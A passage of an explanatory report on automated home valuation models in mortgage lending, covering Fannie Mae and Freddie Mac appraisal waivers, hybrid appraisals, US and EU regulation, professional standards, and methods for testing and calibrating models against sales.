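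Both companies widened these options in 2025. Fannie Mae (2024) announced that, from the first quarter of 2025, the highest loan-to-value ratio for a waiver on the purchase of a main or second home would rise from 80% to 90%. For a waiver with property data, the ratio would rise from 80% to the loan programme's limit. Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Matrix* (2026) sets that limit at 97% for a fixed-rate loan on a one-unit main home.

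Freddie Mac made the same two changes for purchases. *Loan Quality Advisor enhancement to support ACE and ACE+PDR Expansion* (2024) gave the start date as 24 March 2025, but Freddie Mac later moved it up to 24 February. Freddie Mac calls a waiver ACE, short for automated collateral evaluation. Its guide now allows plain waivers on loans of up to 90% of the home's value for purchases and for refinancings in which the owner takes no cash out. For cash-out refinancings, the ceiling is 70% for a main home and 60% for a second home. The lower ceilings make sense because a high estimate lets the owner borrow more cash against the same house.

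Fannie Mae expanded its use of hybrid appraisals over the weekend of 22 March 2025, according to Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Hybrid Appraisal Expansion* (2025), and Freddie Mac did the same on 7 April. Freddie Mac had previously accepted hybrids only when a lender had to upgrade an inspection-based waiver to an appraisal, but it now accepts them for purchases and both types of refinancing. Neither company sets a lower loan-to-value limit for hybrids.

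FHFA, the regulator of both companies, expected the higher waiver ceilings to help particularly first-time buyers and people on low to moderate incomes. These buyers tend to have small deposits, so the 80% ceiling had excluded many of them. Small deposits also give the lender less protection if a home is overvalued. If a home bought with a 90% loan is really worth 10% less than its price, the deposit no longer protects the lender, although loans above 80% normally carry mortgage insurance.

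### One loan through the software

Suppose a couple agrees to buy a one-unit main home for $400,000 and applies for a fixed-rate loan of $360,000. Their lender enters the application into Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's underwriting software, before ordering any appraisal. The program assesses the borrowers and the loan, and searches past appraisals for the address. It finds one from 2021 that was not flagged for overvaluation. The loan meets the other conditions, and the lender receives an offer to waive the appraisal.

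The loan-to-value ratio is exactly 90%. If the couple borrowed another $100, Fannie Mae would round the ratio up to 91%, and the loan would no longer qualify for a plain waiver. If nothing changes, the lender can accept the offer and use $400,000 as the value, provided the offer is no more than four months old when the couple signs.

Now suppose the couple decides to keep some savings and borrow $380,000, or 95%. The lender resubmits the application, because only the final submission counts. This time Fannie Mae offers a waiver with property data, so the lender sends a data collector to the home and submits the results to Fannie Mae.

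Then another change to the loan ends that eligibility too. In some cases, Fannie Mae still lets the lender give the data from the visit to an appraiser for a hybrid appraisal. Fannie Mae's *Hybrid Appraisals* (2025) also describes a more direct route, in which the software's first message offers a hybrid appraisal and the lender then orders the property data. Either way, the appraiser studies the data, adds comparable sales and other information, and sends back an opinion of value. The lender submits the report to an electronic portal, where Fannie Mae's software scores it, and then does its own review.

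If the appraiser arrives at $390,000, the lender has to use that figure because it is lower than the price. The ratio is then 97.4%, which rounds up to 98% and exceeds the programme's limit. The couple must borrow less, renegotiate the price or find another loan. Under the waiver, the ratio would have been 95%.

Freddie Mac's software works in much the same way. Since May 2025, its feedback to the lender has included the minimum valuation the loan needs, from a waiver up to a traditional appraisal, according to Freddie Mac's *May 2025 Release Notes* (2025). The lender may choose a more thorough valuation if the loan is eligible for it. When the property data or appraisal arrives, the software reassesses whether the lender gets relief. A change to the price, the loan amount or the estimated value cancels a waiver offer, and the new submission may not produce another.

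### U.S. Bank's refusal

A loan that qualifies under these rules can still fail to meet a bank's own requirements. In July 2026, U.S. Bank reminded the housing finance agencies and smaller lenders it buys loans from that it "will not accept Hybrid Appraisals or Property Data Reports". Housing finance agencies are public bodies that help people buy homes, often first-time buyers with small deposits. U.S. Bank's *Reminder* (2026) applies to loans that meet Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's standards and requires either a full appraisal or a waiver that doesn't call for a property data report.

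The bank therefore won't buy a loan on a home that a trained collector inspected and an appraiser valued, even though it will buy one on a home that nobody inspected. It gives no reason, but liability may be part of the explanation. Property data come with duties to vet collectors and check their work, and a bank that buys loans from many lenders would find those duties hard to supervise. If so, the refusal is weak evidence about the accuracy of hybrid values.

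U.S. Bank's rejection of the inspection-based waiver and the hybrid matters most for buyers with deposits below 10%. They can't get a plain waiver either, so in practice they need a full appraisal. Other lenders have used waivers more eagerly. McNamara (2026) reports in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* that AnnieMac and Lower were relying on waivers and in-house teams to avoid delays when the new appraisal format arrived.

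### Software that checks the appraiser

When an appraiser does value the home, software usually reviews the result. Fannie Mae's Collateral Underwriter compares each report with the company's records, including what other appraisers have reported about the same homes. It also looks for comparable sales the appraiser could have used. The lender gets a risk score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the riskiest, along with messages about particular problems.

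Suppose an appraiser lists a comparable at 1,800 square feet, but three earlier reports put it at 2,000. The appraiser has probably added too much to its price for the difference in size, which makes the home under appraisal look more valuable. The software doesn't replace the appraiser's value with its own, but an underwriter who sees its message can ask the appraiser to explain or correct the entry. If the answer isn't convincing, the lender can pay for a review or a second appraisal.

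A score of 2.5 or less makes the loan eligible for relief from certain promises about the appraised value, whether the appraisal is traditional, hybrid or desktop. Above 2.5, the lender doesn't get this relief and has a stronger reason to examine the report. Freddie Mac has a similar program, Loan Collateral Advisor, and its *Collateral Representation and Warranty Relief with an Appraisal* explains how the program's results affect the decision on relief.

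Having software check an appraisal has an advantage over asking a person to review a model's figure. The appraiser forms an opinion before the software scores it, so the score can't influence that opinion. This independence may weaken over time, though. Lenders benefit from low scores, and appraisers who learn which comparable sales produce them could start choosing those sales. Appraisals would then agree with the software more often without being any more accurate.

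Private firms sell similar checks. National Mortgage News' *AI disruption, UAD 3.6 rules bring upgrades to appraisal tech* (2026) describes a Veros product that shows an appraisal alongside public records and listings, with up to 15 photographs of the home and the same number for similar homes. Class Valuation, which manages appraisals for lenders, combines AI analysis with human review and takes on the risk of having to buy back loans with qualifying appraisals. It tells lenders they don't need to review those appraisals themselves, and cites a pilot with more than 20 lenders. Taking on the risk is more persuasive than a claim of accuracy because the firm loses money if its checks fail, but it also chooses which appraisals qualify.

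### When a lender uses a model's value directly

A lender that keeps its loans has more freedom, within the law, to use a model's figure as the home's value. Home equity loans, which let owners borrow against their homes, are a common example. The lender then has to write its own rules for when to send a case to a person. The usual triggers are a low confidence score, a high loan-to-value ratio, disagreement between models, and a type of home that models value badly.

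Many lenders run models in a sequence called a cascade. The software first tries the model that has tested best in the area. If that model returns no value or a low confidence score, the software tries the next. If none passes, the lender orders an inspection or an appraisal. The lender has to fix the order in advance so nobody can keep trying models until one gives a value high enough to approve the loan.

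The confidence score and the loan-to-value ratio work best as a joint test. An estimate has to be 25% too high before an 80% loan exceeds the home's value, but only 11% too high for a 90% loan. If errors are unbiased and bell-shaped, the chance that the loan exceeds the home's value is:

| Standard deviation of the model's error | 80% loan | 90% loan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 13% |
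| 15% | 5% | 23% |

A lender willing to accept a 5% chance that a loan exceeds the home's value could use the model for loans of 80% of the estimated value if the model's expected error is no more than about 15%. For 90% loans, it would have to send every home with an expected model error above about 7% to a person. A single confidence threshold for all loans would be too strict for the first group or too loose for the second. Large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, so a careful lender would set the limits lower and test them against later sales.

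Disagreement between models is harder to interpret. Suppose two models each have an error of 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the models use much of the same data. Their estimates will differ by more than 10% on about one home in nine. If every home were equally hard to value, lenders could not use the size of that difference to judge how far the average of the two estimates was from the true value. In practice the difference is useful because models tend to disagree more about homes that are harder to value.

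Two models may agree on a wrong value because both rely on the same outdated record. A lender therefore also needs to use information that doesn't depend on the models, such as a recent building permit or a borrower's report of major work, to decide when to order an inspection or appraisal.

### Dutch and British practice

Dutch lenders use a form of desktop valuation in which a registered valuer checks a model's estimate without visiting the home. The borrower or a mortgage adviser orders it online and supplies some facts about the property. The model then calculates a value, and the valuer checks it against nearby sales and other information. If the valuer can support the figure, the lender receives a valuation with the valuer's name on it. Otherwise, the borrower needs a full valuation with a visit.

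Some Dutch lenders used to accept the model's figure alone. European Banking Authority guidelines that took effect in mid-2021 called for a valuer on new loans, with models only supporting the valuer's work, and desktop valuations replaced the model-only ones. The National Mortgage Guarantee, a Dutch scheme that covers lenders' losses on many home loans, has accepted desktop valuations for loans of up to 90% of the home's value. Dutch buyers can borrow up to 100%, so those with little savings still need a full valuation.

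An American desktop appraiser develops a value from comparable sales, while the Dutch valuer mainly decides whether an existing figure is acceptable. This is quicker and should catch large errors, but it is less likely to correct small ones. If the model values a home at €400,000 and the valuer would have put it at €385,000 without seeing that figure, the valuer may well confirm €400,000 as close enough. The lender then never sees the lower estimate, which it could have averaged with the model's.

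In Britain, many lenders accept a model's valuation without using a valuer, especially when an owner moves a mortgage to a new lender or borrows a modest share of the home's value. Each lender sets its own limits on the loan-to-value ratio, the property's value and the model's confidence score. Lenders commonly send newly built and unusual homes to a surveyor, who may value the home from a desk or visit it.

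Some automated valuations go to a surveyor only if the borrower disputes them, and borrowers have no reason to dispute a high value. Suppose two homes are each worth £300,000, and an unbiased model values one at £280,000 and the other at £320,000. The first owner complains and a surveyor corrects the value to £300,000, but the second owner doesn't complain. The average value is now £310,000, about 3% too high, even though the surveyor was right. To avoid this bias, a lender also has to send some high values to a surveyor.

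## What laws and professional standards require of a person

Regulators can require a lender to show that its model works, or they can require a qualified person to take responsibility for each value. American law takes the first approach for some loans and the second for others. European banking rules require a valuer when a bank makes a new loan and allow greater use of models afterwards. Professional standards govern what a valuer may sign, but they don't bind lenders, so they don't determine whether a loan needs a valuer's signature.

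### When an American bank needs an appraiser

US bank regulators generally require an appraisal for home loans above $400,000. At or below that amount, a bank may use an "evaluation", an estimate of market value that needn't come from an appraiser (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Agencies Clarify Expectations for the Use of Property Evaluations*, 2016). Regulators proposed raising the threshold from $250,000 to $400,000 in 2018, after bankers and others complained about the time and cost of appraisals, according to the ABA Banking Journal, a trade magazine.

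The threshold depends on the size of the loan, regardless of the home's value or the loan-to-value ratio. A $397,000 loan on a $410,000 home, 97% of its value, needs only an evaluation. A $450,000 loan on a $1.5 million home needs an appraisal, although the lender would still be well protected if the home were worth half as much. The threshold therefore limits what a bank can lose on a single unappraised loan, but doesn't ensure that appraisers check the homes that models value badly.

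Other rules override the threshold. Loans that qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac are exempt from the bank regulators' appraisal requirement, so the companies' own rules apply, and even a large loan can get a waiver. Stricter rules cover "higher-priced" mortgages, whose interest rates exceed a benchmark by a set margin. The lender needs a written appraisal for these loans, based on a visit to the home's interior. Loans of up to $34,200 are exempt, and the limit rises to $35,500 on 1 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *US Regulators Raise 2027 Appraisal Exemption Threshold for Higher-Priced Mortgages to $35,500* (2026). Loans that meet the federal "qualified mortgage" standard are also exempt.

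| Bank loan | Federal minimum |
|---|---|
| $380,000, not eligible for sale to either company | Evaluation |
| $450,000, not eligible for sale to either company | Appraisal |
| $800,000, eligible for sale to Fannie Mae | Fannie Mae's own requirement, possibly a waiver |
| $380,000, higher-priced and not exempt | Appraisal with an interior visit |

### Whether a model's figure can be the evaluation

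A model can supply the value in an evaluation, but the bank needs more on file than the model's figure. Under guidelines that bank regulators issued in 2010, the evaluation should list its data sources and include evidence of an inspection, photographs, and descriptions of the neighbourhood and market. vLex's *Final Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines (Part 2)* summarizes these guidelines as requiring the preparer's name and signature only "when an evaluation is performed by a person", which implies that an evaluation may have no human author.

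The value must also reflect the home's actual condition. A model that works from public records usually lacks this information, so someone may have to look at the home even if no one gives an opinion of its value. The guidelines are flexible about method, and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, has pointed out that they don't require the use of comparable sales.

Appraisers dislike how widely banks use this option. In a letter to the banking agencies, published by the Appraisal Institute, a coalition of appraisers' groups complains that models and estate agents' estimates now account for a significant portion of the country's valuation work.

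### The quality-control rule

Congress ordered federal agencies to regulate lenders' models in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis. Six agencies issued the rule in 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to mortgage lenders and to companies that package mortgages for investors. As set out in eCFR's *Quality control standards*, these firms must maintain policies and controls designed to:

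1. make the model's estimates highly reliable;
2. stop anyone from manipulating the data;
3. seek to avoid conflicts of interest;
4. have random samples of estimates tested and reviewed;
5. keep the model's use within nondiscrimination law.

Congress set the first four requirements, and the agencies added the fifth. The agencies' draft required firms to "avoid" conflicts of interest. After two commenters pointed out that Congress had written "seek to avoid", the agencies corrected the wording, so firms must try to avoid conflicts but don't have to guarantee that there are none.

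A lender can meet all five requirements without anyone examining an individual home. People still have to choose the model, protect its data and test it, but the rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual estimates. It also sets no minimum accuracy, confidence score or sample size.

The rule covers credit decisions about a borrower's main home, including new loans, changes to existing loans and cuts to a home equity credit line. According to the agencies' explanation in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), it doesn't cover models that lenders use only to monitor existing loans or to review completed valuations, or models that appraisers use in making an appraisal.

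Whether the rule covers an estimate therefore depends on how the estimate is used. A bank that uses a model's $400,000 estimate in an evaluation must control the model's quality, but it has no such duty when it orders an appraisal and the appraiser consults the same model. The agencies explained in the Federal Register (2024) that an appraiser must reach a conclusion that is "supportable independently" and doesn't rely on the model. They added that lenders could hardly check the models of all the appraisers they work with. The agencies kept models used in evaluations within the rule because the people who prepare evaluations need no licence and rely on models more heavily.

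A few commenters objected that appraisers might misapply models that nobody had checked. Others replied that compliance costs would discourage appraisers from using models to catch obvious errors. Commenters also noted that the better models are often too expensive for appraisers, so an appraiser may consult a weaker model than the lender's. The exclusion is reasonable if appraisers form their own view after seeing a model's figure. To support this assumption, the agencies cited appraisers' professional duties but no evidence about how appraisers behave.

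For appraisal waivers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, not the lender, must control the quality of their models. Many commenters had said lenders couldn't do this because the two companies keep their data and tests private. One commenter wanted borrowers to receive the valuation behind a waiver, but the agencies replied that this was outside the scope of the rule.

### Why the rule sets no accuracy standard

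The agencies received about 50 comments. Most commenters favoured letting each firm design controls to suit its size and lending. They mainly argued that detailed requirements would soon be out of date or would deter firms from adopting better methods. The minority wanted standard tests and confidence scores. One argued that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large, and another argued that small banks may prefer clear instructions.

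The agencies sided with the majority, replying that models and their uses vary too much for uniform requirements and that many lenders already follow official guidance on testing. The variation is a good reason not to prescribe an algorithm, but a weaker reason to leave out any common measure of accuracy, because a lender can calculate the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price for any kind of model. MISMO's common confidence score, introduced after the agencies issued the rule, uses the same 10% range. A single pass mark would be harder to justify, since it might rule out models in rural areas where appraisers also make large errors.

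The fifth requirement drew the most detailed objections. Small banks and credit unions can't inspect a vendor's algorithm, and many make too few loans for a meaningful statistical test. One commenter warned that community banks might return to appraisals, which would discourage lending in rural areas. Several commenters wanted vendors to have the duty instead.

The agencies answered that the law requiring the rule covers lenders and issuers, and that these firms can get help from vendors and outside testers. Nondiscrimination law already applied to models, but the agencies wanted a separate duty to have controls in place. They argued that a single biased model could do widespread harm because it can value so many homes.

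That argument applies to ordinary errors too. A careless appraiser affects only the homes they appraise, while a model with a faulty adjustment for age may repeat the mistake on every old house in a county. A random sample has a good chance of exposing a mistake like that.

### Proposals in 2026

The five requirements were unchanged in June 2026, but there is pressure to change the thresholds and guidelines around them. An executive order in March, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), directed the agencies to consider wider use of alternative models, AI valuation tools, and desktop and hybrid appraisals. They were also to consider simpler qualifications for appraisers and fewer appraisal requirements for low-risk loans, such as refinancings with a low loan-to-value ratio. The order doesn't change any thresholds.

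In August, three lenders' groups asked regulators to raise the $400,000 threshold to $625,000 and adjust it every year, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). A bank could then make an 80% loan without an appraisal on a home worth about $780,000, compared with $500,000 now. The groups would keep the requirement for an evaluation, according to ICBA (2026), the community bankers' association and one of the three.

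The same letter asks regulators to let banks use automated tools, without prior approval, for the main review of a valuation. If regulators agreed to both requests, a bank could base a $600,000 loan on a model's estimate and have software review that estimate. The review would be a weak check unless the two programs used different data.

The Appraisal Institute (2026) welcomed the order's aim of expanding access to mortgages and said appraisers are already adopting AI. The appraisers' coalition, however, wants regulators to show with evidence, before raising the threshold, that fewer appraisals wouldn't create unacceptable risks for lenders or borrowers.

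The order's suggestion about refinancing at low loan-to-value ratios fits the risk better than a higher dollar limit does. The ratio depends on an estimate that nobody has checked, but a low ratio leaves room for error. If a model values a home at $600,000, a $300,000 loan appears to be 50% of its value. If the home is worth only $400,000, the loan is actually 75% of its value, and the lender still has a cushion of $100,000. The same error on a loan that appeared to be 80% would leave the lender $80,000 short.

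### European rules for new and existing loans

The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU bank supervisors, is stricter about new loans. Its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) call for an independent, qualified valuer to value the property, normally after inspecting it inside and out. For homes in well-developed markets, the valuer may work from a desk with the support of a statistical model. A bank therefore can't rely on a model's figure alone when it makes the loan, however well the model has performed in tests. The valuer may be a bank employee but must be independent of the decision to lend.

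The EU's capital rules, which determine how much of its own money a bank must hold against its loans, also require an independent valuer. The revised version, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to use cautious valuation criteria that exclude expected price rises and allow for the possibility that current prices are unsustainable. An accurate prediction of today's sale price isn't enough, because the home may sell for much less if the borrower defaults in ten years.

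Banks may, however, use models to monitor the value of homes securing their loans, which they must do at least every three years, and to identify the homes that need revaluing. The models must take account of the property and its location, and the bank must test them regularly against actual sale prices. If the bank has information that a home's value may have fallen materially relative to the general market, a qualified valuer must review the valuation.

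Models have less room to raise a value. When a bank revalues a home, it generally can't count more than the home's average value over the past eight years or its value when the loan was made, whichever is higher. Improvements that clearly add value are an exception. Suppose a home was worth €300,000 when the bank made the loan, its average value since then is €340,000, and a model now puts it at €400,000. Without such improvements, the bank can count only €340,000. The cap limits the damage from a model that follows a boom too closely or a valuer who is too optimistic.

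Lighter rules for monitoring are practical because a bank with 100,000 mortgages can't easily send a valuer to every home every three years, and it already has a valuer's figure from when it made each loan. The American agencies also treat monitoring separately, on the grounds that the lender has already made its decision. Their quality-control rule requires tests for models that help decide new loans but excludes models used only for monitoring, though banks must still follow general guidance on managing models. The EU does require models that monitor existing loans to be tested against sale prices.

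### What a valuer's signature means

Under the International Valuation Standards, whose current edition took effect on 31 January 2025, a model can't produce a compliant valuation without a valuer's professional judgement. The valuer has to decide whether the model suits the task, check that its inputs are appropriate and its output reasonable, and keep a record of the work. A lender may still use a model alone where the law allows it, but can't describe the result as a valuation under these standards.

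The European Valuation Standards, written by TEGOVA, a federation of valuers' associations, also treat the model as the valuer's tool. Matysiak's account of the European rules makes clear that this condition is hard to meet when vendors disclose little about how their models work.

The American standards, known as USPAP, require an appraiser to "be aware of, understand, and correctly employ" the recognised methods needed for a credible appraisal. One commenter on the quality-control rule took this to mean that an appraiser who uses a model needs a basic understanding of how it works. An appraiser could meet that modest test by knowing that the model uses boosted trees and public records, without being able to explain why it returned $400,000 for a particular house. The stronger safeguard is that the appraiser must support the final value with other evidence and sign a certification that the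 conclusions are the appraiser's own.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value many British homes, has gone further on disclosure with its standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, which took effect on 9 March 2026. Surveyors must tell clients in writing, in advance, when and for what purpose they will use AI in a way that materially affects the service. They must also record how reliable they judge its output to be. Where AI produces too many outputs to check individually, the standard allows surveyors to check random samples regularly. In those cases, much as under the American rule for lenders' models, a person is responsible for the system without examining every value.

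Even where a valuer must sign each valuation, the signature doesn't show how closely the valuer checked it. A valuer who spends 15 minutes on each desktop valuation could approve 30 in a working day. If the valuer changes none of them, the model may have been right every time, or the valuer may have deferred to it. American law requires random-sample testing of lenders' models, but it doesn't require anyone to compare samples of an appraiser's values with later sale prices. A lender could therefore comply with every rule and know more about its model's accuracy than about its appraisers'.

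## Testing and calibrating a model against sales and appraisals

A lender checks a model's accuracy by comparing its estimates with sale prices that the model had no access to. American law requires lenders to test random samples, and MBA NewsLink notes that they can do this themselves or hire an outside firm. Kennedy (2023), head of the testing firm AVMetrics, told regulators that very few lenders can test models thoroughly. AVMetrics benefits if lenders believe this, but a good test does take a lot of data and care.

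### Running a blind test

The lender first draws a sample of homes that resemble those it lends on. Clear Capital's *How to Conduct a Bulletproof AVM Test*, a guide from a company that sells its own model, recommends more than 1,000 addresses with values from the past 90 days. If 80% of the estimates for 1,000 homes fall within 10% of the benchmark, the margin of sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. If those homes are split evenly across 20 counties, each county has 50 homes and a margin of about 11 points.

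The lender then sends the vendor the addresses but withholds the prices. Each quarter, AVMetrics sends every vendor the same list of between 750,000 and 1.2 million homes and allows 48 hours for a reply, which leaves less time to look up the prices.

Vendors can still find many of the sale prices, because they buy public sales records for their models. Mercury Network's *AVM Validation* describes how another firm avoids this problem by testing on homes whose loans haven't closed yet. The firm collects data on 15,000 to 16,000 such homes a week, each with a contract price, an appraisal or both.

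The asking price is harder to hide from a model. Kennedy reports that AVMetrics now uses a method that stops models from relying on it, and that most vendors consider this method fairer. A lender could do something similar by saving a model's estimates every month and testing the last one made before the home went on the market. The lender would then have to adjust for any change in local prices between that estimate and the sale.

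When the estimates come back, the lender calculates the errors and the hit rate, which is the share of homes for which the model returned a value. A model can look accurate because it returns no value for difficult homes. If one model values 95 out of 100 homes and 80% of its values are within 10%, it has produced 76 good values. If a second model values only 60 of the homes and 90% of its values are within 10%, it has produced 54. To compare the two models' accuracy fairly, the lender should use only the homes that both valued.

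### Breaking down the errors

A model with good overall results may do badly in one market, so the lender repeats the calculation by area, price band and property type. Kennedy (2021) ranked models for nine combinations of property type and price band in Los Angeles County. Four models appeared in the rankings for six of the nine combinations, but none appeared in all nine.

Grouping homes by sale price can make an accurate model look biased. Suppose a model correctly values 100 identical homes at $400,000, and by chance half of them sell for $430,000 and half for $370,000. If a lender sorts the homes by sale price, the model will seem to undervalue expensive homes and overvalue cheap ones. Sorting by the model's estimate suits lending better, because the estimate is what the lender has when it approves the loan.

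### Checking the forecast standard deviation

Many models attach a forecast standard deviation to each estimate. *Metrics Matter*, a 2005 article by Gordon, Freddie Mac's director of collateral modelling, defines this as the expected standard deviation of the eventual sale price around the estimate, as a percentage. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of sale prices should fall within one forecast standard deviation of the estimate, 80% within 1.28 and 90% within 1.65.

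Suppose a model gives an error of 8%, as one standard deviation, for each of 200 homes, which then sell. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 137 of the homes (68%) should sell for within 8% of the estimate. If only 116 do (58%), the model is overconfident, meaning that its stated error is too small. On a bell curve, 58% of results lie within 0.806 standard deviations of the centre, so the true standard deviation is 8% / 0.806, or 9.9%.

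The wider ranges provide a further check:

| Range around the estimate | Sales expected inside if 8% is right | Sales expected inside if 9.9% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% either way | 137 | 116 |
| 10.2% either way | 160 | 140 |
| 13.2% either way | 180 | 163 |

If the true figure were 8%, 116 or fewer of 200 homes would fall inside the range only about once in 1,000 tests. In a sample of 50 homes, 29 or fewer, the same 58%, would fall inside it by luck about one time in 12. Even with 200 homes, the true figure could plausibly be from 8.6% to 11.5%.

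For a lender making a 90% loan, an error of 9.9% instead of 8% raises the chance that the loan exceeds the sale price from about 11% to 16%. These chances are higher than those given earlier for cascades because the error here is a percentage of the estimate, not of the home's value. Models can also be underconfident. If 160 of the 200 homes had sold within 8% of the estimate, the true error would be about 6.2%, and the lender might be paying for appraisals it didn't need.

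In practice the stated figure varies from home to home, so Gordon checks whether each price falls within that home's own range, then counts the successes. Opposite errors can cancel out in the total. If 78 of 100 suburban homes and 58 of 100 rural ones pass, the overall rate matches the expected 68%, even though the ranges are too wide in the suburbs and too narrow in rural areas.

Lenders also need to know how a vendor calculates its scores. ICE's *Automated Valuation Models*, a vendor's brochure, defines the confidence score as 100 minus the forecast standard deviation, so a home with a forecast standard deviation of 8% scores 92. On MISMO's scale, which gives the chance that a valuation is within 10% of market value, the same home would score about 79. Mercury Network found that many vendors subtract a private confidence score from 100 and call the result a "forecast standard deviation",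 though it may not match the model's real errors.

### Setting limits on use

The lender can use these results to decide which estimates to accept. In an example from South Carolina, Kennedy grouped one model's estimates by forecast standard deviation and set the limit at 12%, which left more than 75% of them usable. The usable estimates had a mean absolute error of 5.3%, and 88% of them were within 10% of the benchmark.

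Those two figures fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 6.6%. But 2.9% of the estimates were more than 20% too high, over 20 times the share expected from that curve. A model can pass the 68% check and still produce too many severe overvaluations, so a lender should count them directly.

PwC's *AVM Benchmarking Survey* (2026), which covered 11 of the 20 largest British lenders, found that lenders limit their use of automated valuations in two stages. They first exclude homes by location, value, construction or form of ownership, then cap the loan-to-value ratio according to the model's confidence. These lenders used a model's value for 23% of new loans to owner-occupiers, up from 11% in 2022, and for 43% of remortgages. The figure was only 3% for new loans to landlords, partly because the lender also needs to know the rent and whether the home is fit to let.

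### Conformal prediction

The forecast standard deviation is easiest to interpret if errors follow a bell curve, but the South Carolina example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong for large errors. Conformal prediction, a newer method, builds ranges from a model's past errors without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution.

The analyst trains the model on one set of sales and uses it to estimate the prices in a second set, called the calibration set. Suppose the sale price is within 16% of the estimate for about 900 of 1,000 calibration sales. The analyst then puts a range of 16% either way around each new estimate, so an estimate of $400,000 gets a range of $336,000 to $464,000. At least 90% of these ranges should contain the sale price, provided the new homes come from the same market as the calibration sales.

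That guarantee holds for homes on average but can fail in a particular district. Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, tested the method on 26,362 sales of Oslo flats. Overall, the 90% ranges contained the sale price about 90% of the time, but the simplest version made them too wide in some districts and too narrow in others. Giving more weight to nearby calibration sales helped. In one version, a sale 800 metres away counted half as much as one next door.

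Another version trains the model to predict a low and a high price, then widens or narrows that range using the calibration errors. It gave fairly even results across Oslo and needed almost no local weighting. Hjort (2022) had earlier found in *House Price Prediction with Confidence* that this approach produced narrower ranges than the basic method on nearly 30,000 Oslo sales.

Even the narrowest ranges in the later study had a typical width of about 32% of the sale price. A range that wide can be well calibrated and still leave a lender unsure whether the home is worth more than the loan. A 90% loan on the $400,000 home would be $360,000, well above the bottom of its range. The study also mixed sales from 2016 and 2017 at random, so it doesn't show whether the ranges would stay accurate after a market turned. A lender using the method would have to keep replacing old calibration sales with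 new ones.

### Appraisals as benchmarks and training data

Appraisers can help calibrate a model by supplying values for homes that haven't sold, rating condition and quality, and reviewing the model's largest errors. Supplying values is the most useful of these where sales are scarce, but also the riskiest. The IAAO allows independent appraisals to substitute for sales when there are too few.

Some vendors prefer to test models against appraisals even when sales are plentiful. Ulch, in *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods*, written for Clear Capital, argues that refinancing appraisals make the best test because the model usually has no listing or new sale price to copy. This is an advantage, and lenders often use models under the same conditions. But Ulch acknowledges that an appraisal is an opinion of value, not a market price.

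If appraisals in an area run 5% too high, an unbiased model tested against them will look nearly 5% too low, while a model that is 5% too high will look accurate, so a lender that relies on the test will choose the worse model. This risk is plausible because *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) reports that appraisals for purchases come in at or above the contract price in the vast majority of cases. Gordon likewise warned that models' values tend to average slightly below appraisals.

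Random errors in appraisals distort the test too. Suppose a model's errors do have a standard deviation of 8%, and appraisers' errors have a standard deviation of 6% and are unrelated to the model's. The difference between the model's estimate and the appraisal then has a standard deviation of 10%, so only 58% of appraisals fall within 8% of the estimate. A well-calibrated model would therefore look as overconfident as the one that got 116 out of 200.

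The distortion reverses when the model was trained on appraisals, because it may repeat appraisers' mistakes. If the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.7, the gap shrinks to 5.7% and 84% of appraisals fall within the 8% range, so the model looks better than it is. More appraisals won't expose the problem, since they contain the same mistakes. Even if the lender used machine learning to find and remove patterns in appraisers' errors before training, it would need some sales to learn those patterns from.

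A lender should therefore keep some sales out of training and test the model on them, even if there are only a few dozen. It also needs to know what went into the model. Matysiak recommends that vendors give banks details of the types of model they use and the results of bulk accuracy tests. A statement of how much the training data relied on appraisals would be just as useful.

### Condition ratings and outliers

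An appraiser's ratings of condition and quality can fill gaps in public records, but IAAO cautions that the ratings are subjective and take training to use well. If one appraiser rates a house "average" and another rates it "good", and the model adds 10% for the better grade, the choice of appraiser changes a $400,000 value by $40,000.

Appraisers who know what a home sold for may let the price influence their rating. If the price is surprisingly high, for example, they may decide that the kitchen must be better than it looked. The rating then gives the model information about the price it is supposed to predict, which makes the model look accurate on sold homes but doesn't help it value unsold ones. Tax assessors who move their values towards known sale prices make those values look more accurate in the same way. The simplest remedy is to have appraisers rate condition before they see the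 price.

Appraisers also review outliers, the homes where the estimate and the price are furthest apart. They may find a sale between relatives, a wrong floor area or a feature that the model can't handle. IAAO advises correcting the data where possible and otherwise removing the home from the sample. Removal is sensible for a sale between relatives, but removing an unusual house that sold on the open market hides a failure of the model, and lenders will encounter similar houses.

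Removing too many outliers can make a bad model pass. In the earlier example, 84 of the 200 homes sold outside the 8% range. If a reviewer finds reasons to remove 30 of those 84, then 116 of the remaining 170 homes, or 68%, are inside the range, and the overconfident model passes. To prevent this, the lender can set the grounds for removal in advance, have the reviewer also apply them to a random sample of accurate estimates, and publish the results with and without the removals.

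If appraisers change the model's values, IAAO wants the changed values tested too. The lender has to keep both the original and changed values to tell whether the changes helped.

### Ranking models by area

Since no model is best everywhere, lenders that use several can rank them for each area. Mercury Network ranks models by county, using a score that combines the hit rate with the shares of estimates within 5%, 10% and so on up to 50% of the benchmark. An estimate within 5% counts in all of these shares, so the closest estimates raise the score most. The standard score weights high and low errors equally, but Mercury Network suggests that lenders may want to penalise overvaluation more heavily.

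The ranking determines the order in which a cascade tries the models, and lenders usually stop after three. ICE retests its eight models every month and reorders them based on the results.

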